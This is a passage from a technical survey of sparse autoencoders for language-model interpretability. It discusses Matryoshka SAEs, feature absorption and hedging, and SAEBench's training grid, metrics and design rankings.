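| Absorbed | **p**, silent when the child is present | **p** + **c** | 1 | 2 |

Training a flat SAE, meaning one without nested prefixes, favours the absorbed solution, which saves an active latent.

Matryoshka training adds a prefix, which here contains only the first latent. On a token with the child, the clean solution's prefix reconstructs **p** but misses **c**, for a squared error of 1. In the absorbed solution, the first latent is inactive on that token, so the prefix misses both directions and the error is 2. Averaged over the parent's tokens, absorption reduces the number of active latents by *q* and increases the prefix error by *q*.

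If the loss adds a penalty λ for each active latent, absorption gives a lower loss than the clean solution in a flat SAE whenever λ is above zero. With the prefix, this requires λ above 1, at which point leaving out a feature of strength 1 would also lower the loss. *HiPACE* (2026) gives a matching condition for children of strength α: a child's latent fires when λ is below α², provided the first latent already represents the parent. BatchTopK has no λ, but a latent saved on one token can be used on another, and the error it removes there takes the place of λ.

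The argument depends on the parent's latent coming first, but a commenter on Nabeshima's post gave an example in which it might not. A parent of strength 2 on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the average squared error if the SAE does not reconstruct it, whereas a child of strength 10 on 15% of tokens adds 15. The SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. At equal strengths, the order can reverse if the child is present on more than half of the parent's tokens. A first latent that points along **p** + **c** and does not activate when the parent appears alone then has an average prefix error of 1 − *q*, which is less than the clean solution's *q*.

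Absorption lets an SAE use fewer active latents, so avoiding it makes reconstruction worse at a fixed L0. Nabeshima expected this of any method that prevents absorption, and found that Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed about as well as flat SAEs 0.4 times their size. Bussmann and colleagues measured a smaller drop on Gemma 2 2B, where their Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations at an L0 of 40, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE.

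### A toy tree and a model of children's stories

To test whether the incentive works in practice, Bussmann and colleagues built artificial data from a tree of features. Each feature is either present or absent, and a child can appear only when its parent does. Each present feature adds its own direction to a 20-dimensional vector. They trained a flat ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on these vectors, each with as many latents as there were features.

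In the flat SAE, parent latents did not fire when one of their children was present, and the children's decoder columns contained the parent's direction. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents kept firing, and the decoder columns matched the true directions with only slight mixing. The Matryoshka SAE achieved this in most runs of Nabeshima's version of the experiment, but sometimes a latent, usually just one, got stuck in a bad state.

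The next test used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In a flat SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest equivalent often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which each had their own latent. Someone interpreting the larger SAE could easily conclude that the model does not treat "Lily" as a female name.

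Nabeshima then trained SAEs with 25,000 latents. In the flat SAE, the closest match to the original latent fired only on variants of "she". The Matryoshka SAE had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with the original's, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue.

This example was handpicked, but Nabeshima also ran a broader comparison. It matches each latent in a small SAE to the latent in a large SAE whose activity is most correlated with it, then averages these correlations. Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than flat ones at most places in the model, at least for the smaller reference SAEs. The exceptions were the residual stream before the first block and the output of the first attention layer. Nabeshima still saw what looked like absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs, though less often. The comparison also assumes that a small SAE's latents are worth preserving, and later experiments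 cast doubt on that.

### Feature hedging

In the toy tree, parent latents pointed slightly towards their children and fired more strongly when a child was present. This mixing remained when Nabeshima included every possible prefix in every batch. The commenter then trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent with two children, and that latent mixed the parent with its children in the same way, so the problem affects narrow SAEs in general. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named the effect and studied it in detail.

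The parent and child from the earlier calculation show where it comes from. Suppose the prefix has one latent, which fires at strength 1 on every parent token. If it points along **p** + *a***c**, its average error is

$$(1-q)\,a^2 + q\,(1-a)^2$$

The first part is the error on tokens without the child, where the latent adds a child component that isn't there, and the second is the error on tokens with the child, where it adds too little. The sum is smallest at *a* = *q*, so the best direction is **p** + *q***c**, the average of the parent's tokens. The error is then *q*(1 − *q*), compared with *q* for the pure parent direction. With *q* = 0.2, hedging reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.16.

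If the latent's strength can vary from token to token, as in a real SAE, the best direction contains slightly more of the child, about **p** + 0.24**c**. This agrees well with the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, who trained a single latent on a parent whose child appeared 20% of the time and found that the child's share of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's.

They repeated the experiment with other relationships between two features. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and only the frequency of the second changed:

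| Second feature's frequency with the first / without it | What the single latent learned | Did a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% (independent) | the first feature | not needed |
| 20% / 0% (parent and child) | the first plus some of the second | no |
| 20% / 10% (positively correlated) | the first plus some of the second | yes |
| 10% / 20% (negatively correlated) | the first minus some of the second | no |

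The penalty helps only where hedging makes the latent fire more often. If the second feature sometimes appears alone, a latent that includes it also fires on those inputs, and the penalty discourages this. A child feature never appears alone, so including it does not increase the penalty. Even with independent features, the SAE was imperfect because its fixed offset absorbed 0.2 of the second feature's direction.

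When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both correlated features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Hedging therefore happens when an SAE has too few latents, and it comes from the reconstruction error. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse as the dictionary gets wider. Hedging changes both a latent's encoder row and its decoder column, whereas absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder column intact and changes its encoder row so that the parent doesn't fire.

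Measuring hedging in a language model is harder, because nobody knows the true features. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained both the extended SAE and an unextended copy on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, a new latent for that feature should take over that part. They therefore measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

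On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty limits hedging between positively correlated features.

In one case they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

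A Matryoshka SAE's smallest prefix is a narrow SAE. Bussmann and colleagues' first prefix has 2,048 latents, a width at which flat SAEs hedge heavily, so the nested loss introduces hedging while reducing absorption.

The damage can spread to the children's latents. Suppose a parent has two children, **c**₁ and **c**₂, and its latent points along **p** + 0.2**c**₁ + 0.2**c**₂. On a token with only the first child, the parent's latent leaves 0.8**c**₁ − 0.2**c**₂ unexplained, so the first child's latent learns to subtract the second child. Nabeshima proposed this explanation for the small negative overlaps between siblings in the toy tree. Ablating the first child's latent would then also disturb the second child.

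### Reweighting the inner losses

In the parent's encoder row, hedging adds some of the child's direction and absorption subtracts some, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing them by giving each prefix's loss a weight β. Setting the weight to zero for every prefix except the whole dictionary gives a flat SAE, and equal weights give the standard Matryoshka SAE.

The effect of β shows up in the two-latent example. If the first latent points along **p** + *a***c**, the child's latent can supply the missing part of **c** whenever the child is present. When the child is absent, nothing can remove the surplus, because latent values cannot be negative. The full reconstruction then has an error of *a*², which pushes *a* back towards zero. With weight β on the prefix loss and 1 on the full loss, the best value is

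$$a = \frac{\beta q}{\beta + 1 - q}$$

With *q* = 0.2 and equal weights, *a* is 0.11, about half the optimum for the prefix alone. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces *a* to 0.05, but it also lowers the penalty per active latent at which absorption beats the clean solution, from 1 to 0.25.

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on a toy parent feature with three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's tokens. A β of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. They had started training from the correct solution, so the result shows only that a balanced loss keeps the SAE there, not that training would find it. When the children's frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. The best compromise, about 0.17, left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common.

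They then trained BatchTopK Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Each prefix's weight was a constant multiple of the next larger one's, and they trained ten SAEs for each multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, beat both flat and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three kinds of test:

- feature splitting
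- detecting a concept with a single latent
- targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether ablating one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone

Absorption stayed low. A closely related test, spurious correlation removal, favoured higher multipliers, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Bussmann and colleagues had earlier tried and rejected unequal weights, weighting each prefix by the number of latents it added. The language model's predictions became as good as with BatchTopK, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. Under this rule, the smallest of their five usual prefixes would get a seventeenth of the weight of the whole dictionary, compared with about a third at a multiplier of 0.75. The two results are compatible if a mild reduction in the smaller prefixes' weights helps but a steep one increases absorption.

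In another experiment, they did the opposite and blocked the larger prefixes' losses from changing the earlier latents, which removes the force that pushes *a* back towards zero. Absorption improved at low L0, but concept detection, spurious correlation removal and loss recovered all got worse. More hedging would explain this pattern, although nobody had described hedging in those terms when they ran the test.

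### Later variants and adoption

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to make the general latents reusable across training runs. They started with SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE and ranked the latents in its smallest prefix by their estimated effect on next-token loss. They kept the smallest group that accounted for 90% of the total effect, froze its encoder rows, and retrained everything else from scratch. After seven rounds of this, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

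New SAEs built around these 197 encoder rows improved on several SAEBench metrics, especially absorption, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. The frozen latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, which could have been an unfair advantage, but SAEs that applied the limit to every latent showed similar trends. When Martin-Linares and Ling used 197 random encoder rows instead, training left the corresponding latents almost inactive.

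Researchers have also used the method outside language models. *VFUSE* applies it to a protein model, with a separate weight for each prefix, and *CFM* (2026) combines it with BatchTopK to describe each image patch with about 12 of 8,192 latents. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to the vectors that represent items in a recommender system, and gives reduced splitting and absorption as the reason.

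The largest release so far is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with SAEs of up to about a million latents. All are JumpReLU SAEs trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss plus two penalties, one that holds L0 near a target and one on latents that fire too often. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of instability in SAEs, uses these SAEs for all the results in its main figures.

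In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that early latents fire considerably more often than later ones, as the nested loss should encourage, though not in strict order. They also used prefixes of the single-layer SAEs to initialize SAEs that span several layers. At first, prefixes from different layers often contributed latents for nearly the same concept, so they had to filter out the duplicates.

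The release includes no flat SAEs trained in the same way, so it doesn't show how much the nested loss contributed. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* product page that Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts. McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and say it is an open problem whether the training helps with feature splitting.

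## How SAEBench sets up the comparison

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually train it with their own data and settings, so differences between published results may come from the training rather than the design. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained every design under the same conditions and ran the same eight tests on each SAE.

### The training grid

The suite covers seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues trained each design at three widths (4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents, or 4k, 16k and 65k) and aimed for six L0 values at each width: 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained on the residual stream of two language models, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. That makes 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 combinations.

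An activation vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so the narrowest dictionary has fewer than two latents per number and the widest has 28. An SAE with an L0 of 640 uses an average of 640 latents per token, which is more than a quarter of 2,304. Most researchers work with L0 values between 20 and 200, and SAEBench includes the higher targets to show how each metric changes with sparsity.

Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order, from The Pile, a large public collection of text. The learning rate, batch size and schedule were also the same. Each decoder was initialized as the transpose of its encoder, which Karvonen and colleagues found important for avoiding dead latents.

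With these controls, a difference between two SAEs of the same width and L0 can't come from the training text. Other researchers can add to the grid, because the project's software page, PyPI's *SAE Bench*, links to scripts that repeat the training exactly. In a comment under his team's beta announcement, Adam Karvonen estimated that training six 16k SAEs at different sparsities on 200 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations cost about a dollar in total.

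### What the grid leaves open

The comparison uses only one layer from each model. For Gemma 2 2B, this is layer 12 of 26, and a ranking there may not hold at other layers. In the first version of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were strictly worse at sparse probing in early layers, while results in later layers were mixed.

Training every SAE on the same number of tokens also gives the wider ones more compute. Compute per training step grows in proportion to width, so a 65k SAE takes about 16 times as much as a 4k SAE. With the 65k SAE's compute, the 4k SAE could have trained on 8 billion tokens. This may not matter much, since the 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs reached most of their final scores on many metrics within 50 million tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training, in which case the grid understates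 their performance. Compute also differs between designs of the same width, because Gated and Matryoshka SAEs need more per step.

Using the same learning rate for every design is another compromise. It prevents researchers from tuning a favourite design more carefully than the rest, but the rate may suit some designs better than others.

The L0 targets cause the most practical trouble, because the four designs with a sparsity penalty may miss them. The highest target was 640, yet L0 values in the suite go up to about 1,000. If a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both aim for 40 but the JumpReLU SAE ends up at 60, it uses 50% more latents per token, which could explain a better reconstruction.

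As with the sparsity-fidelity frontier, the solution is to compare whole curves, using the L0 that each SAE actually reached. SAEBench's PyPI page recommends testing a new design by training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside matching baselines. In one chart, Karvonen and colleagues average scores over L0 values from 40 to 200. They warn readers to use it to see the effect of width and not to compare designs, because each design's SAEs are spread differently over that range.

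SAEBench also tests Gemma Scope, an earlier public release of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind with up to a million latents. These SAEs show what happens at greater widths, but their training data and training length differed from those of the other SAEs, so they don't belong in a comparison of designs.

### Reconstruction and automated interpretability

Karvonen and colleagues group the eight metrics under reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and disentanglement, and present the results so that higher is always better. A full evaluation takes just under two hours per SAE on a consumer graphics card, plus some preparation that all SAEs share.

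SAEBench computes loss recovered on 3,200 text sequences of 128 tokens. The formula given earlier is equivalent to one minus the SAE's damage to the next-token loss, as a share of the damage from zeroing the activations:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\text{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

This form shows how much extra loss a small difference in score represents. In the earlier example, where zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 10, an SAE with a score of 0.95 added 0.40 to the loss. An SAE with a score of 0.97 would add only 0.24, which is 40% less. The same test run also measures L0, on a larger sample of text.

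Automated interpretability uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to test whether a short description can predict when a latent fires. For each of 1,000 sampled latents, the model reads text that makes the latent fire, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 unmarked sequences make the latent fire. Ten of these sequences are random, and four come from text that activates the latent. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

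This scale has a high baseline, because a judge that always answers "none" is right on 10 of the 14 sequences (71%) if none of the 10 random sequences activates the latent. The sample excludes dead latents, so an SAE with half its dictionary dead can score as well as one that uses all of it.

### Concept detection

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a human-labelled concept. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a document is in French. For each task, the test averages each latent's activations over the tokens of each text and picks the *k* latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then trains a logistic regression probe on those latents alone and measures its accuracy on 1,000 new texts. Karvonen and colleagues use *k* = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on *k* = 1, where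 a single latent has to represent the concept. A similar probe on one dimension of the residual stream, without an SAE, is about 65% accurate on Gemma 2 2B.

The software now includes a second version of this test, which has 113 tasks and uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularise each probe. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found this version more reliable than the first.

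The absorption metric tests whether latents that detect a token's first letter fail to activate on some tokens starting with that letter. It takes vocabulary tokens made only of English letters and trains a logistic regression probe for each letter on the language model's activations. The probe's direction **p** stands in for the letter's true direction, such as "starts with E". The test then finds the letter's main latents, starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding another only if it raises the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by more than 0.03. Allowing extra latents avoids penalizing an SAE for feature splitting, such as having separate latents for "E" and "e".

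On test tokens, each latent contributes $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$ to the letter direction. A token counts towards absorption if the probe classifies it correctly, but the main latents contribute less than the original activation contains and other latents make positive contributions. Its score is the others' share:

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i \in \text{others}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p} + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}$$

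Suppose the main latent contributes 2 to the "elephant" activation's component along the "starts with E" direction, and an "elephant" latent contributes 6. The absorption score is then 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. If the test also included three tokens without absorption, which score zero, the average would be 0.19. The published figure is one minus the average, so it would be 0.81.

SAEBench's absorption metric builds on work by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, who counted absorption only when ablating the absorbing latent changed the model's answer to a spelling question. That test works only in early and middle layers, because by the later layers the model has already copied the spelling information to another token. SAEBench's version works at any layer and also detects absorption that is partial or shared among several latents.

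The drawback is that the score counts very small overlaps, because the default settings place no minimum on another latent's contribution. If the main latent contributes 9 out of a total of 10 and twenty unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each, the score is 0.10, although none of them has taken over the concept.

### Disentanglement

The four remaining metrics change some latents and check whether only the intended concept is affected.

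RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues designed for interpretability methods in general, tests whether an SAE can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The inputs are prompts about cities and Nobel Prize winners that the language model already completes correctly. To change Paris's country to Japan, the test encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", copies some of Tokyo's latent values to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often other attributes, such as the language, stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. A method that trains its own directions in the activations reaches 0.87, which serves as a practical ceiling. Since the mask learns from labelled examples, a good score shows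 that a suitable set of latents exists, but not that a researcher would find it without labels.

The unlearning metric tests whether an SAE can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other knowledge. The test looks for latents that fire often on biology text related to weapons but rarely on Wikipedia articles. When one of these latents fires, the test replaces its value with a large negative number. It then measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, using only questions that the unmodified model reliably answers correctly. The test tries 16 combinations of settings, discards those that reduce accuracy on the unrelated questions to 99% or below, and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology. Gemma 2 2B performed well enough on only one of the existing sets of unlearning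 questions, so the metric tests unlearning on that set alone.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) set latents to zero. Karvonen and colleagues consider this a stricter test of whether a few latents hold the whole concept. Pushing one important latent far enough can change a model's behaviour even if a dozen others also carry the concept, but zeroing removes the concept only if all the latents that carry it are zeroed.

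Both metrics come from an earlier paper by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, and both choose latents by attribution to a linear probe. A latent's attribution is

$$(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{w})\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-})$$

where **w** is the probe's weight vector and the second bracket is the difference between the latent's average value on texts with the concept and on texts without it. A latent that fires equally on both gets zero, however strongly its direction affects the probe.

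SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. Its training data contain biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so profession and gender always go together and the classifier uses both. The test trains a second probe on gender alone, finds the latents with the largest attributions to it, and sets them to zero. It then measures how well the biased classifier recognises professions in a balanced set, which also has female professors and male nurses:

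$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. In the 2024 experiments on Pythia-70M, a biased classifier had 72% accuracy on profession. Ablation with the best SAE raised this to 91% and lowered the classifier's accuracy on gender from 77% to 52%, close to chance. If the oracle reached 95%, the SCR score would be 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. The score can be negative if the ablation also damages the profession signal.

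The starting accuracies of 72% and 77% average 74.5%, close to the maximum possible average of 75%. In half of the balanced set, gender and profession correspond to the same answer, so the classifier can get both right. In the other half they correspond to opposite answers, so any answer is right about one and wrong about the other.

The test works only if the classifier uses both signals, which depends on how it is trained. Karvonen and colleagues found that a classifier trained with large batches on Gemma 2 2B learned almost nothing about gender, while smaller batches gave a more even mix. SAEBench uses batches of 16. It averages SCR over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the product categories, the unwanted signal is whether the review is positive or negative.

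TPP needs no artificial bias, so it works with any dataset that has several classes. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories and trains a separate probe for each. It zeroes the latents that contribute most to one class's probe, then checks how much accuracy every probe loses. If $A_j$ is the original accuracy of the probe for class *j*, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the ablation of class *i*'s latents, then

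$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

This is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with the two accuracies reversed, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but the benchmark's output uses the drop. For example, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a results file for a 32k SAE from outside the grid. Ablating 20 latents per class lowered the targeted probes' accuracy by 0.279 and the others' by 0.170, for a reported score of 0.108 (the figures are rounded).

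The same file shows how much one TPP score can hide:

| Dataset | Drop for the targeted class | Drop for the other classes | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.430 | 0.320 | 0.110 |
| Product reviews | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.106 |

The two scores are almost equal, even though the ablation had a much larger effect on biographies than on product reviews. On biographies, it nearly destroyed the targeted probes and badly damaged the rest. On product reviews, it had little effect on the targeted class or the others.

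SCR and TPP scores also depend on how many latents are ablated. Karvonen and colleagues run both metrics at several settings, up to 500 latents, and focus on 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. The 2024 version of these metrics could also use a language model to filter the chosen latents for interpretability. Scores with and without the filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves the filter out.

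Both tests normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so that only the chosen latents change. The tests therefore don't directly penalise poor reconstruction. But if the SAE fails to capture part of the gender signal, that part stays in the error, where the classifier can still use it.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues report the eight metrics separately instead of combining them into a single number. People use SAEs for different purposes, and someone who wants readable latents may not care much about reconstruction. The metrics also have different scales and amounts of noise, so any set of weights would be arbitrary.

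The metrics have very different scales. On one public SAE, Chanin measured about 0.84 for automated interpretability, 0.71 for RAVEL and, with 10 ablated latents, 0.17 for SCR and 0.03 for TPP. If the metrics were simply averaged, doubling the TPP score would raise the average less than a 5% improvement in automated interpretability.

Rescaling the metrics before averaging them can change which SAE wins, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose SAE A has a loss recovered of 0.98 and an SCR of 0.20, while SAE B has 0.96 and 0.35. B wins on the plain average, by 0.655 to 0.590. Suppose also that loss recovered ranges from 0.95 to 0.99 across the suite, and SCR from 0.10 to 0.50. If each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A's scores become 0.75 and 0.25, B's become 0.25 and 0.625, and A wins on the average by 0.50 to 0.44.

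Karvonen and colleagues sum up the results for Matryoshka SAEs by counting the metrics they win, which is also a form of weighting. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP all use the same collections of biographies and product reviews, so a design that happens to represent professions well can win on all three. The tests that depend on labels cover only a few concepts and a small part of each dictionary.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether an SAE is the right tool. Simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to cover a wide range of properties.

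### How the result for ReLU SAEs reversed

In the first version of SAEBench, a beta released in December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about absorption in ReLU SAEs. They reported that ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, absorbed less than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They concluded that the field had made absorption significantly worse by adopting designs with better reconstruction. This fitted the worry that training for reconstruction at a given sparsity distorts concepts.

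The beta comparison was much narrower than the later grid. For Gemma 2 2B, the team had trained only ReLU and TopK SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had been trained for much longer, which by itself increases absorption. The SAEBench beta noted this difference and also reported that many latents in its ReLU SAEs were dead.

For the full release in March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues retrained the ReLU SAEs with an improved recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024. The beta had used the original method of Bricken and colleagues. The ReLU SAEs now had the most absorption of any design, and Karvonen and colleagues concluded that dead latents had probably caused the different result in the beta.

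This explanation makes sense because dead latents effectively make an SAE narrower, and narrower SAEs show less feature absorption. The beta's ReLU SAEs may have looked better only because they had learned fewer specific concepts.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because the absorption metric also changed. In the beta, a token counted as absorption only if the main latents failed to identify its letter and another latent supplied at least 40% of the letter direction. The paper's version also counts partial absorption and much smaller contributions. Running the new metric on the old SAEs would separate the effect of retraining from that of the new definition.

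The beta's ReLU and TopK SAEs were trained on similar numbers of tokens and had the same nominal widths, but this wasn't enough for a fair comparison because they differed in how many latents were in use. L0 doesn't show this difference, since it counts only the latents that fire on each token, and automated interpretability skips dead latents. A fair comparison requires training each design with a recipe that keeps its latents in use, and then checking for dead latents.

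## Results on reconstruction and automated interpretability

The designers of Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs each published a comparison in which their own design reconstructed activations about as well as its rivals or better. The comparisons used different language models, and they did not all match widths or measure reconstruction in the same way:

| Comparison | Language models | Widths | Measure | Result |
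|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated against ReLU | a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | ReLU 50% wider | loss recovered | Gated better at every site |
| TopK against Gated and ReLU | GPT-2 Small | equal | squared error and next-token loss | TopK level with Gated on error, ahead on loss; ReLU behind on both |
| JumpReLU against Gated and TopK | Gemma 2 9B | equal | next-token loss | JumpReLU at least as good as both |
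| BatchTopK against TopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | equal | squared error and next-token loss | BatchTopK better than TopK, comparable to JumpReLU |

The first improvement, from ReLU to Gated SAEs, was the largest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at many sites, a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents as a ReLU SAE to reach the same loss recovered. They gave the ReLU SAEs wider dictionaries to match the extra compute used to train Gated SAEs, so the advantage at equal width was even larger.

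Gao and colleagues matched widths instead. Gated SAEs need more compute per training step than TopK SAEs, so a tie on squared error at equal width means a modest win for TopK at equal compute. TopK's advantage over the other designs was larger on next-token loss than on squared error.

Dead latents complicate these comparisons because the teams used different methods to prevent them. In the JumpReLU comparison, many of the Gated SAEs' latents were dead at one of the three layers, which may explain some of JumpReLU's lead at that layer.

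### The ranking in SAEBench

SAEBench removes most of these differences by training every design on the same data. For 65k SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues rank the designs on loss recovered as follows, from best to worst:

1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. p-annealing
7. ReLU

Between L0 values of 100 and 500, the first five perform about equally well, and only p-annealing and ReLU remain clearly behind. The ranking mostly matches what the designers reported, except that JumpReLU ranks below TopK.

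The gaps shrink partly because loss recovered has little room to rise near 100%. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A difference of half a percentage point in this range can therefore be substantial.

Rounding also hides small differences. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, re-evaluated SAEBench's ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs as baselines for a new design. They point out that SAEBench runs Gemma 2 2B in a low-precision number format, so the measured increase in next-token loss moves in steps of 1/64, or about 0.016. One step equals roughly 0.16 percentage points of loss recovered. At an L0 near 320, the 65k JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both add 0.031 to the loss, or two steps, so one could be noticeably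 worse than the other and still get the same score.

Squared error has no such limit. These are some of Yin and colleagues' results for 65k SAEs, with the L0 that each one actually reached:

| Language model | Design | L0 | Squared error | Added next-token loss | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 127 | 1.664 | 0.156 | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 86 | 1.418 | 0.094 | 67% |
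| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 80 | 1.416 | 0.094 | 90% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 59 | 2.68 | 0.341 | 67% |
| Pythia-160M | JumpReLU | 36 | 2.15 | 0.241 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 40 | 1.82 | 0.170 | 88% |

(Squared errors are on different scales for the two language models.)

ReLU SAEs are clearly the worst at reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, a ReLU SAE with 127 active latents adds 0.156 to the loss, while a TopK SAE with 40 active latents adds 0.141.

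JumpReLU and TopK are nearly tied on Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU uses six more latents per token for the same error, which puts TopK ahead by about 2%. With 4k latents and an L0 target of 320, JumpReLU does better. Its error is 11% lower than TopK's, and although it uses 9% more latents per token, TopK's results suggest that this many extra latents would reduce the error by only 4% or 5%.

On Pythia-160M, TopK leads by a wide margin, but dead latents seem to explain the gap. Only 27% of the JumpReLU SAE's 65,536 latents, or about 17,700, fire on the evaluation text. The 16k TopK SAE has a similar number of live latents, about 16,200, and an error of 2.08 at an L0 of 40. Interpolating the TopK results to an L0 of 36 gives an error of about 2.16, nearly the same as the JumpReLU SAE's 2.15 at that L0. JumpReLU's selection rule therefore seems to work as well as TopK's here, but its training left most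 of the dictionary unused. By contrast, JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents in the original experiments on Gemma 2 9B.

BatchTopK does not always lead TopK either. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of data selection, trained both on an image model with the Matryoshka loss. It reports the same squared error for both, 0.32 at an L0 of 16, although the TopK SAE had 529 dead latents and the BatchTopK SAE had 230.

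### Where the ReLU gap comes from

Shrinkage explains only part of why ReLU SAEs do worse than TopK SAEs. When Gao and colleagues corrected the values of the active latents in trained ReLU SAEs, the gap narrowed but did not close. The remaining gap must come from the dictionary directions or from the encoder's choice of latents.

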